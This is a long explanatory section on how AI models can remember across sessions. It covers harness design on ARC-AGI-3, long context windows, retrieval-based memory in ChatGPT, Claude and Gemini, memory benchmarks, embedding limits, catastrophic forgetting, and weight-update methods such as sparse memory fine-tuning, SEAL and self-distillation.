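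The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much context management can matter. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools, its context and what it remembers between requests. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also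 dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison on non-public games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

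| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results on the two harnesses and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort on both, the gap is 36 points. More effort mostly helps on the Standard harness but makes little difference on the other, perhaps because the extra thinking partly makes up for earlier thinking that the model can no longer see.

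Both harnesses used the same weights, so the difference must come from what the model could carry from one action to the next. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar task quickly within a session. It also suggests that Astra's notes were a poor substitute for its reasoning, even though ARC Prize found them unusually precise and dense. The harnesses also differ in compaction, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of keeping the reasoning.

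The gain doesn't seem to depend on OpenAI's software. The vendors NVIDIA and Strands Agents each claim that their own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% or close to it. Strands also gave the model tools for running commands and searching files, so better memory may explain only part of the improvement.

None of these results shows that a model keeps what it has learned. To test that, an examiner would have to let Astra master a game and replay it in a new session, and check whether playing fifty games makes the model faster at the next one. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

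### Could a long enough window be enough?

Amodei has made the best-known case that a long enough context window might serve as memory. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025, he said that models already learn within their context, that windows would eventually reach 100 million tokens, and that developers might train models specifically to learn over such a window. At the rate estimated above, 100 million tokens would hold more than four years of office work. A week earlier, he had said on another podcast (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025) that a window of 100 million words was already possible and that the obstacle was running it for users. He thought such a window would fill many, but not all, of the gaps left by the lack of continual learning.

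His best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. He told Patel that unfamiliarity with the code was not one of the main complaints he saw about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product.

Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code is a written record of much of what an engineer needs to know. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and what his audience likes. Amodei answered that a model could study Patel's past edits, read what viewers write and ask him questions. That would probably recover much of what the editors learn. But some of their knowledge comes from making a cut, seeing Patel's reaction and trying something else, and a context window can't contain the results of attempts the model hasn't made.

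Cost is a more immediate obstacle. With the cache in the example, 100 million tokens would take up 33 terabytes for one user. The most advanced AI chips hold a few hundred gigabytes each, so the cache would fill about a hundred of them. At Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, reading that much text once would cost $1,000, although OpenAI charges separate rates for text already in a cache. Amodei calls this an engineering problem, and there are ways to reduce the memory needed. Storing each number in one byte would halve the cache, and colleagues could share the part that holds their firm's documents. Even so, context windows have been slow to grow. Transformer notes that Google's old flagship, Gemini 1.5 Pro, already had a window of two million tokens, twice the size of Astra's.

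Interference may get worse as windows grow. A four-year record would contain outdated prices, abandoned plans and every mistake alongside its correction. Chattaraj and Raj found that models had great trouble picking out the latest of many values, though with far shorter inputs. When Patel raised the general problem, Amodei suggested that models may decline because developers train them on shorter texts than they later have to handle. Astra's results up to a million tokens make it plausible that better training helps. But Patel pointed out that if training texts are longer, developers can train on fewer of them with the same amount of computing. A window of 100 million tokens would also be a hundred times longer than any in the table above.

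The most fundamental objection concerns consolidation, which in people gradually turns many separate episodes into general knowledge, so an experienced editor doesn't reread six months of emails before each cut. A model with a very long window has to work out the general lessons again from the episodes each time, unless it has written them down. Compaction produces such lessons but usually discards the episodes behind them. Khoja and Hiscott also think long windows are no substitute for a dedicated long-term memory.

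Amodei partly accepts this in his own proposal. On Cheeky Pint, he added that a system could update the model's weights while the model works through its context. Such a system would not depend on the window alone, but the weight updates could cause catastrophic forgetting.

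## Notes, databases and retrieval as memory

An external store keeps text outside the model, so the model doesn't have to reread four years of work before every answer, and a new note can't damage what is already in the weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all remember their users this way. But the system has to choose what to save before anyone knows what will matter, and then find it again months later.

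### From a remark to an answer

Suppose a user tells her assistant in March that Priya, her firm's head of finance, has approved €40,000 for a trade fair. In September the user asks who can sign off on extra spending for the fair. To use what she said in March, the assistant has to get six steps right.

The system first has to identify the remark as worth saving. The memory feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in April 2024 relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Such a system would probably not have saved Priya's approval if the user mentioned it in passing while asking about hotels.

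The system then writes a note, which has to make sense without the conversation around it. OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party for "next Saturday," which is wrong a week later because it doesn't include a calendar date.

The third step is indexing, which prepares the note for searching. Systems usually divide long texts into chunks first, which can separate related sentences. If one chunk ends with the name of the fair and the next begins "Priya approved it," a search for the fair may find only the first. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, found that smaller chunks made specific passages easier to find but didn't help with summarising a novel.

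For each chunk, many systems also compute an embedding. This is a list of numbers from a neural network whose training gives texts with similar meanings lists that point in similar directions. When the September question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too and searches for the stored ones closest in direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of the first list × length of the second)

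The length here is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. A result of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these invented ones have three, and each has a length of 3:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question: who can sign off on extra spending for the fair? | (2, 1, 2) | – |
| Priya approved €40,000 for the trade fair | (2, 2, 1) | 8/9 = 0.89 |
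| Priya has moved to the Lisbon office | (1, −2, 2) | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| The office kitchen closes at six | (−2, 1, 2) | 1/9 = 0.11 |

Keyword search is the older alternative. BM25, a standard formula for it, ranks texts by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. It would find Priya's approval through the shared word "fair," but would miss it if the user had asked about "the Hanover event."

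Next, the application inserts the best matches into the context window, but the model may not use them. *CMI-Mem* (2026) warns that a model can detect a conflict between a retrieved note and what it learned in training, and still answer from its training.

The last step is revising notes that have become false. In June, Priya moved to a different job in Lisbon. If the application retrieves only the closest match, the March note, the assistant will send the user to someone who can no longer approve anything. Retrieving two notes would have been enough here, but in a store with thousands of notes, many others about spending would rank above the one about Lisbon. Deleting the March note would also be a mistake, because an auditor may want to know who approved the original budget. The system should instead record that Priya was head of finance until June. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes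 such a design, which keeps a timeline of when each fact entered the record and when a later one replaced it.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions on when their assistants save memories. Since 2025, ChatGPT has had a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and chooses what to remember. The 2026 version continually updates a broad summary and can change "going to Singapore in July" to say that the trip has happened. Claude's older memory also summarised chats, once every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the current version saves individual topics during the chat, so a changed deadline is available in the next conversation.

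The table also draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Some features depend on the user's plan or region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can draw on | A summary or a list of saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, uploaded files, and connected apps such as Gmail | Saved topics and past chats, with a separate memory for each project | Facts the user asks it to save, past chats, and connected Google apps such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube |
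| When it reads them | When they are likely to improve a response, not every time | Saved topics carry over to new chats, and on paid plans Claude searches old chats on request | When it personalises a response, which the user can switch off for a single chat |
| What the user can edit | Correct the summary, edit or delete saved memories, or ask it not to mention something | Read, edit or delete any topic | Add, edit or delete saved facts, and connect or disconnect apps |

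Deleting one copy of a piece of information may not make an assistant forget it. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the memory that came from it. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, because Gemini could get the information again from either source. Anthropic avoids some of this trouble by never saving certain details, such as government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks.

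Because these memories are text, users can move them between products. In Google's *Make the switch*, users ask another company's assistant for a summary of their preferences and paste it into Gemini. A memory stored in a model's weights would be much harder to transfer.

Automatic summaries can also lose things that a user saved deliberately. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complains that the change to summaries was very disruptive because they had used saved memories to configure ChatGPT. This is a single complaint, and OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list of saved memories.

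### Agents that keep notes for themselves

An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as filling in forms on a website. Its most useful notes may be about how to do the work rather than about the user.

*MemGPT* (2023) was an early design for this. It borrowed from operating systems, which keep the data a program is using in fast memory and move the rest to a disk. MemGPT treated the context window as the fast memory and moved text between it and a larger external store. This made the window seem much longer in conversations and document analysis.

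Today's agents often use ordinary files as memory. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, Claude checks a directory before it starts a task and can create, read, update and delete files there as it works. For example, after several failed attempts to submit an expense claim, an agent could note that the form rejects amounts with a comma, then read the note before its next claim. The blog post *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) describes similar file-based memory in two programming products. Claude Code combines a project's instruction files with notes it saves automatically, while Codex keeps a store on the user's computer, separate from ChatGPT's memory.

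### Testing memory across sessions

In several benchmarks, a system receives a long history in pieces and then answers questions about it. The sizes below come from Hu and colleagues and from *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | History in tokens | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Answer questions about a long chat between two people | About 16,000 | 7,512 |
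| LongMemEval | Answer questions about a user's past chats with an assistant | 115,000–1.5 million | 500 |
| BEAM | The same, with longer histories | 124,000–10 million | 2,000 |
| MemoryAgentBench | Find facts, learn from examples, understand whole novels and replace outdated facts | 103,000–1.44 million | 2,071 |
| LongMemEval-V2 | Answer questions about websites on which an agent has worked | 25–115 million | 451 |

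LoCoMo is now too short to show much about storage, since a million-token context window could hold its whole history dozens of times. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) points out that it also doesn't properly test updated facts. LongMemEval does, but *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports that it changes a fact over at most two sessions. In real use, a fact such as a budget may change more often.

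Published scores don't form a single ranking, because developers mostly test their own systems and choose which model answers the questions. *Beyond Dialogue Time* reports 74.8% on LongMemEval for its own system. Wu and colleagues' best system scored 74.9% on the shorter histories in LongMemEval-V2 and 70.1% on the longer ones. In Hu and colleagues' main comparison on MemoryAgentBench, GPT-5-mini without any external store had the best overall score, 60.6%. *CMI-Mem* reports that the scoring method considerably affects how systems rank on that benchmark.

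OpenAI also reports large gains for ChatGPT's memory between 2025 and 2026. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* shows scores rising from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for long-term accuracy, which is probably OpenAI's test of staying current over time. OpenAI was testing its own product, and even so, about a quarter of the answers on the last measure were wrong.

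### What independent tests found

Hu and colleagues tested five commercial memory systems. They did not build four of them, so their results for those four are more informative than the vendors' own. One of the researchers, Yu Wang, helped create the fifth, MIRIX. Mem0's developers call it "production-ready". All the systems below except GPT-5-mini used GPT-4o-mini to answer, so differences among those systems come mainly from the memory. The two models without a memory store kept as much recent text as fitted in their context windows.

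| System | Overall | Order of events | Updated fact | Updated facts in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no store | 60.6% | 78.2% | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no store | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45% | 5% |
| BM25 keyword search | 41.5% | 74.6% | 48% | 3% |
| MemGPT | 28.3% | 26.2% | 28% | 3% |
| MIRIX | 26.2% | 29.8% | 14% | 2% |
| Zep | 24.0% | 42.5% | 7% | 3% |
| Mem0 | 21.1% | 37.5% | 18% | 2% |
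| Cognee | 20.6% | 26.8% | 28% | 3% |

All five memory systems did worse overall than BM25, a decades-old keyword search method. The comparison is a little unfair to four of them because, to save money, Hu and colleagues gave Mem0, Cognee, Zep and MIRIX chunks of 4,096 tokens throughout, while the other systems got 512-token chunks on several tasks. The models are also old. With the newer GPT-4.1-mini, MIRIX's score rose to 37.7%, still below BM25's score with the weaker model.

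In the test of event order, the system read a novel and chose which event came next. For updated facts, it read many pairs of contradictory statements, numbered in order, with instructions to trust the newer one. The combined questions, such as where a certain person's spouse died, required putting several of these facts together. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 80% of the combined questions correctly with a 6,000-token text, but only 14% with a 32,000-token text.

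But these scores probably understate how well the systems revise their notes. The newer statements were deliberately false, so a model that relied on its training instead got the question wrong. *CMI-Mem* therefore cautions against treating the scores as a pure measure of memory. Priya's move doesn't contradict anything a model learned in training, so it should be easier to accept. Even then, a model that answers correctly may still act incorrectly. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that checks whether an agent acts on the latest value, for example by looking at the final state of the records it was supposed to change.

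A model that uses a store with similarity search has particular trouble declining to answer. The search normally returns the nearest notes even if none is relevant, so the model has to recognise that the answer isn't there. LongMemEval includes questions whose answers never appeared in the chats. LongMemEval-V2 has questions with false premises, though Wu and colleagues don't report these separately in their main results.

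### The limits of search

There is a mathematical limit on what a search with one embedding per text can find. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a store of *n* texts in which any group of *k* might be the right answer to some request. They required every right text to beat every wrong one by a similarity of at least 2γ. The embeddings then need at least this many numbers:

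*d* ≥ ln(number of possible groups of *k*) ÷ ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof is short:

1. Scale every embedding to length 1. Each group needs its own request embedding, one that ranks that group first.
2. Two requests with different groups must rank at least one pair of texts in opposite orders, each by the required margin. This forces their embeddings to be at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the request embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
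4. In *d* dimensions, volume grows with the *d*th power of the radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* balls fit. There can't be more groups than that.

With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, retrieving groups of ten notes from a store of 10,000 requires embeddings of only 33 numbers. Retrieving groups of a thousand from a million texts requires 3,296, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The limit therefore matters for a request like "every customer we have ever given a discount" in a big company's records, but it doesn't explain why an assistant fails to find one budget note.

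Real search models fail well below the limit. Weller and colleagues invented 50,000 people with lists of things they like, then asked questions such as who likes apples. Each question had two right answers, yet the embedding models struggled to get even 20% of them into their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 people, the best models put fewer than 60% of the right answers in the top two, although embeddings of 12 numbers can in principle solve it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) studies this gap between what embeddings could represent and what models learn to do with them. BM25 was nearly perfect on the original lists, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses."

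Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it had all 46 lists in its context window, so the difficulty was in the search.

An agent can partly get around this by searching more than once. It could find Priya's approval, then look up Priya and discover that she has changed jobs. Wu and colleagues tested this by storing an agent's past work as files and letting a version of Codex search them. It scored 74.9% on the shorter histories, against 51.0% for the best simple embedding search, but took 108 seconds per question instead of 0.2. A different model also ran the file search, GPT-5.4-mini instead of the small Qwen3.5-9B, so the method may not explain the whole gain. The agent still has to suspect that there is something to look up, and if it assumes that Priya is in the same job, it has no reason to make the second search.

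### More than a filing cabinet?

Wu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that external memory can make an agent better at its job, as well as store records. They compared two versions of the same embedding search. One retrieved excerpts from the records of an agent's past work, and the other also retrieved notes on procedures and pitfalls that a model had written from those records.

| Questions about | Shorter histories: excerpts only | Shorter histories: with notes | Longer histories: excerpts only | Longer histories: with notes |
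|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to carry out a task | 41.5% | 52.8% | 29.3% | 43.4% |
| Recurring pitfalls | 20.7% | 41.4% | 24.2% | 31.0% |

Everything in the notes was already in the records. The notes helped because a model had worked out the general lessons in advance, a crude form of consolidation that a long context window doesn't provide. Some of the lessons came from failures, since only 52% of the recorded attempts had succeeded.

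These results, however, come from answering questions about the work rather than doing it. As evidence that memory also helps agents do the work, Wu and colleagues cite five earlier papers in which stored procedures, knowledge of an interface or known failure modes improved agents' performance. In one of them, *ChemAgent*, a system reasoned better about chemistry by using a library that it updates itself. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, also treats memory for self-improvement as a category separate from memory for facts. The filing cabinet objection is therefore too strong, although this evidence doesn't show how far an agent can improve over a long series of tasks.

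A system can have the right lesson in front of it and still fail to apply it. In the questions about pitfalls, an inexperienced worker sends a message and a screenshot, and the system has to recognise what is going wrong, as an experienced colleague often could from the screenshot alone. When Wu and colleagues supplied the relevant excerpts and notes directly, GPT-5.4-mini answered 90.5% of the questions about procedures correctly but only 46.7% of those about pitfalls. Having Codex search the full records itself led to better results on pitfalls, but still only 58.6% correct answers with the shorter histories and 51.7% with the longer ones.

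Some skills also depend on seeing many examples at once, which retrieving a handful can't fully replace. Hu and colleagues gave systems thousands of sentences labelled by category, then asked them to label new ones. GPT-4o-mini got 82.0% right with its context window filled with examples, 75.4% with BM25 retrieval and 32.4% with Mem0.

The amnesic patient H.M. got better at tracing a star without remembering that he had practised. An agent with a file of lessons, by contrast, can have a complete record of its practice, but it has to find and read the right part every time. When the search misses, it performs as if it had never practised.

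## Storing new knowledge by changing the weights

A model doesn't have to search for what is in its weights, because it uses them to compute every answer. Developers can add a fact by changing the weights through further training, but this often damages old abilities. Even when it doesn't, the model may learn the fact in a form it can hardly use.

### How learning one task can undo another

Training changes the weights in small steps called gradient updates. The training program measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, as a number called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight the other way:

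new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step.

The smallest model that can forget has one weight, *w*, and outputs *w* times its input. Task A is to double a number, and task B is to multiply it by six. For an input of 1, the loss is (*w* − 2)² on task A and (*w* − 6)² on task B. Training on task A has already set *w* to 2. The gradient for task B, 2(*w* − 6), is then −8, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step on task B raises *w* from 2 to 2.8.

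| Steps on task B | *w* | Loss on task A | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 0.64 | 10.24 |
| 5 | 4.69 | 7.23 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 5.95 | 15.63 | 0.002 |

The updates use only task B's examples, so nothing keeps the loss on task A from rising. This is catastrophic forgetting.

A single weight can't do both tasks. A network with billions of weights often could, but it may still forget the first task while learning the second. For example, a model might have two inputs, multiply each by its own weight, and add the results. In task A the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 2. In task B they are 1 and 1, and the right answer is 6. Weights of 2 and 4 solve both tasks. But if the model has learned task A with weights of 2 and 0, training on task B raises both weights equally, because both contribute equally to the error, and stops at 4 and 2. The model now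 gets task B right but answers 4 instead of 2 on task A.

### Penalties and rehearsal

In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change weights that matter for an old task. Training minimises this total:

loss on the new task + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of *F* × (new value − old value)²

*F* is the weight's Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the model's output on the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts. In the two-weight example, the second weight has no effect on task A because its input there is 0. Its *F* is therefore zero, so it can rise to 4 without penalty while the penalty keeps the first weight at 2. In the one-weight example, the penalty can only produce a compromise, such as *w* = 4, which is wrong for both tasks. Language models probably have this problem to some extent,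 since most of their weights serve many purposes.

Replay is simpler. The developer mixes examples from earlier training with the new ones, so the gradient still reflects every old ability that the examples cover. Alternating between tasks A and B would bring the two weights to 2 and 4. Replay works well, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that a model would have to rehearse more and more as it gained experience. The model has also been through several rounds of training, including for general knowledge and following instructions, and the developer would have to preserve the results of each. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that keeping old training data raises privacy concerns.

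### Changing only a few weights

A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but its added weights help process every token, so training them on one subject can still change the model's answers on another. Lin and colleagues tried to confine each change to weights that the model uses for little else.

They took a design with 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers. In one of the middle layers, they replaced a block in which every weight helps process every token with a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each hold trainable numbers. For each token, the model runs four searches of the table and uses 32 slots from each. Training then changes only the slots that the new text uses unusually often, according to this score:

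score = share of the lookups that go to the slot × log[ ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary training text. If all 1,000 use a slot, its score is zero however often the new text uses it, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Training doesn't change such a slot, which probably helps with something general, such as grammar.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, rewording each fact many times and updating only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, to see how much earlier knowledge it had lost.

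| Method | Fall in score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. The difference is large, and it held up when the researchers varied the settings for all three methods. But the model was small, and a thousand facts is not many for a memory meant to last for years. Most existing models also have no memory layer.

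Goyal and colleagues added memory layers to a model that was already trained. They replaced blocks in three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, and retrained the new parts until the model could write coherent text again. Full fine-tuning then made the model worse at mathematics, while sparse updates caused little forgetting. This is modest confirmation at best, because the paper gives two different sizes for the retraining data, and the best rule for choosing which slots to update depended on which set of questions the model was learning.

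### Learning from the model's own answers

Forgetting also depends on whether the model wrote its own training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from somebody else. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used both methods to train the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on older tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

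An invented example shows why. A model asked for an even number answers 4 in 60% of cases, 8 in 10%, and an odd number in the other 30%. If training only removes the wrong answers, the model will answer 4 in 86% of cases and 8 in 14%. But if the answer key always has 8, supervised training pushes the model towards saying 8 every time. This changes the model much more than removing the wrong answers does, without making it any more correct.

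Shenfeld and colleagues measured the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all answers of old probability × ln(old probability ÷ new probability)

This measure is 0 when the old and new models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The researchers measured it only on the new task, yet it predicted how much the model forgot about the old ones. A curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, they could also calculate which correct labels would change the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model rather than from the rewards.

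*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports this. Supervised training caused severe forgetting when the original model had generated all the examples at the start, but little or none when the model kept generating new ones as it learned. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) mathematically analyzes a much simpler model, in which correct examples can still cause forgetting if training also fits their arbitrary style.

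However, reinforcement learning mainly strengthens answers that a model already gives sometimes. A model that has never read about Priya, the head of finance who approved the trade fair, will almost never name her by chance, so there is no right answer to reward unless someone first supplies the fact.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Research from before 2025 had already shown that training a model on a fact doesn't ensure that the model can use it. The best-known example is the reversal curse, identified by Berglund and colleagues, in which a model that learns a fact in one direction may be unable to use it in the other. For instance, after fine-tuning on text that gave a fictional celebrity's name before her description, Gemini 1.5 Flash usually couldn't name her from the description. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) explains that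 this training makes the description more likely to follow the name but doesn't make the name more likely to follow the description.

Rewording a sentence many times doesn't help if the name always comes first. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reports that only training text with some or all of the sentence reversed helps. Paraphrases are still useful for other reasons. For example, varied restatements made Qwen3 models much better at using invented facts.

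Recent models still show the reversal curse on newly added facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Google's Gemma-3 4B on facts in one direction, and it answered close to 0% of the reversed questions correctly. When they changed the training so that the model also had to fill in hidden words, accuracy rose to 45.0% on fictional celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. It fell back to zero if the name that came first in the sentence was never among the hidden words. Even the successful models seemed to store each direction as a separate entry. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached 50% in a model with a billion weights by changing the training data in a different way.

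The models seem to understand that a relation can be reversed. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this separately and attributed their reversal failures to the order in which models read and write text. Reasoning before answering also helps, though *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that it works less well than having the facts in context.

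The strongest models do better on well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, but the gap vanished when the models only had to pick the right answer from a list. With reasoning, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

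For these models, then, the reversal curse is mostly a retrieval problem. But their training data probably states many of the Wikipedia facts in both directions and in dozens of wordings. A fact from one customer's message lacks that variety unless somebody writes the variations.

### Letting a model write its own lessons

The model itself can write them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced a method called SEAL, which works as follows:

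1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. A training program uses the list to train a LoRA adapter.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. If it does better, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write lists like that one.

They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, using passages that the model could easily understand when they were in its context. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its context.

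| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. After SEAL trained a fairly small model to write better training text, that text worked as well as GPT-4.1's for single passages and better for 200 passages. But the model still answered more than half of the questions wrong. When the passages came one at a time, accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell, so SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. It is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to test a single list of implications. Its reinforcement learning also needs questions with known answers for every passage.

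Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, used facts that no model could already know. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, describes invented but plausible events from 2030 to 2035, such as elections, typhoons and a World Cup. Some questions are about a single fact, some require combining several, and others are about consequences, such as a disaster's effect on the local economy.

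The Synapse training method uses GPT-4.1 to write news articles about the events, along with questions that each have a good and a bad answer. The bad answers include outdated or invented facts and needless refusals. The model first trains on the articles and then learns to prefer the good answers. After learning 542 facts this way, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73.67% of the questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning, with LoRA or on a single layer, reached only about 12%.

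The closest competing methods put the new facts in the prompt instead of changing the weights, and averaged 63.32%. They were much better at single facts (90.86%) but did badly on consequences (32.65%), partly because the model declined to answer 44.13% of those questions. Since Synapse trains a model not to refuse without good reason, some of its lead may come from answering more often rather than from better memory.

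Synapse was weakest on exact figures. In 64.47% of the cases where the best prompting method did better, the answer involved a number, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt fixed this, and the combination did better than either approach alone. It therefore seems sensible to store the general picture in the weights and the precise figures externally.

The method takes a great deal of text. The 542 facts required 210 articles with about 235,000 words, which is more than 430 words per fact, and some 28,000 pairs of answers. The researchers also had to add a similar amount of general training data to protect the model's other abilities, much as replay does:

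| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | Trained on the events only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.46% | 40.35% | 43.76% |
| Following unusual instructions (IFBench) | 22.79% | 13.95% | 24.83% |
| Declining unanswerable questions | 81.01% | 68.99% | 83.33% |

Zheng and colleagues inserted each set of facts all at once. An assistant would have to add new facts every week without losing the earlier ones, which is harder.

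### Turning context into weights

Models often use facts in context better than facts learned through fine-tuning, so several researchers have used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if certain text were in its context window.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer to it, while the student sees only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Because the student learns from its own responses, it stays fairly close to the original model. In a test of software tool use, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right action in 42% of cases without the expert's answer and in all cases with it. The perfect score is unsurprising, but it shows that the teacher was a reliable source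 for the student to learn from.

The researchers then taught one model three skills in a row: answering chemistry questions, using tools and medical reasoning. It kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, performance on each task dropped as soon as training on another began. This is some of the better evidence that a model can learn repeatedly without much forgetting, although the experiment covered only three skills.

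A different approach keeps the weights fixed and trains a smaller replacement for a document's key-value cache. *Cartridges++* (2026) describes a method in which the model first generates practice conversations about parts of the document. Training then adjusts the smaller cache until the model predicts the same words with it as with the text itself. The trained cache can be reused for any number of later requests, but it is a compressed context rather than new knowledge in the weights.

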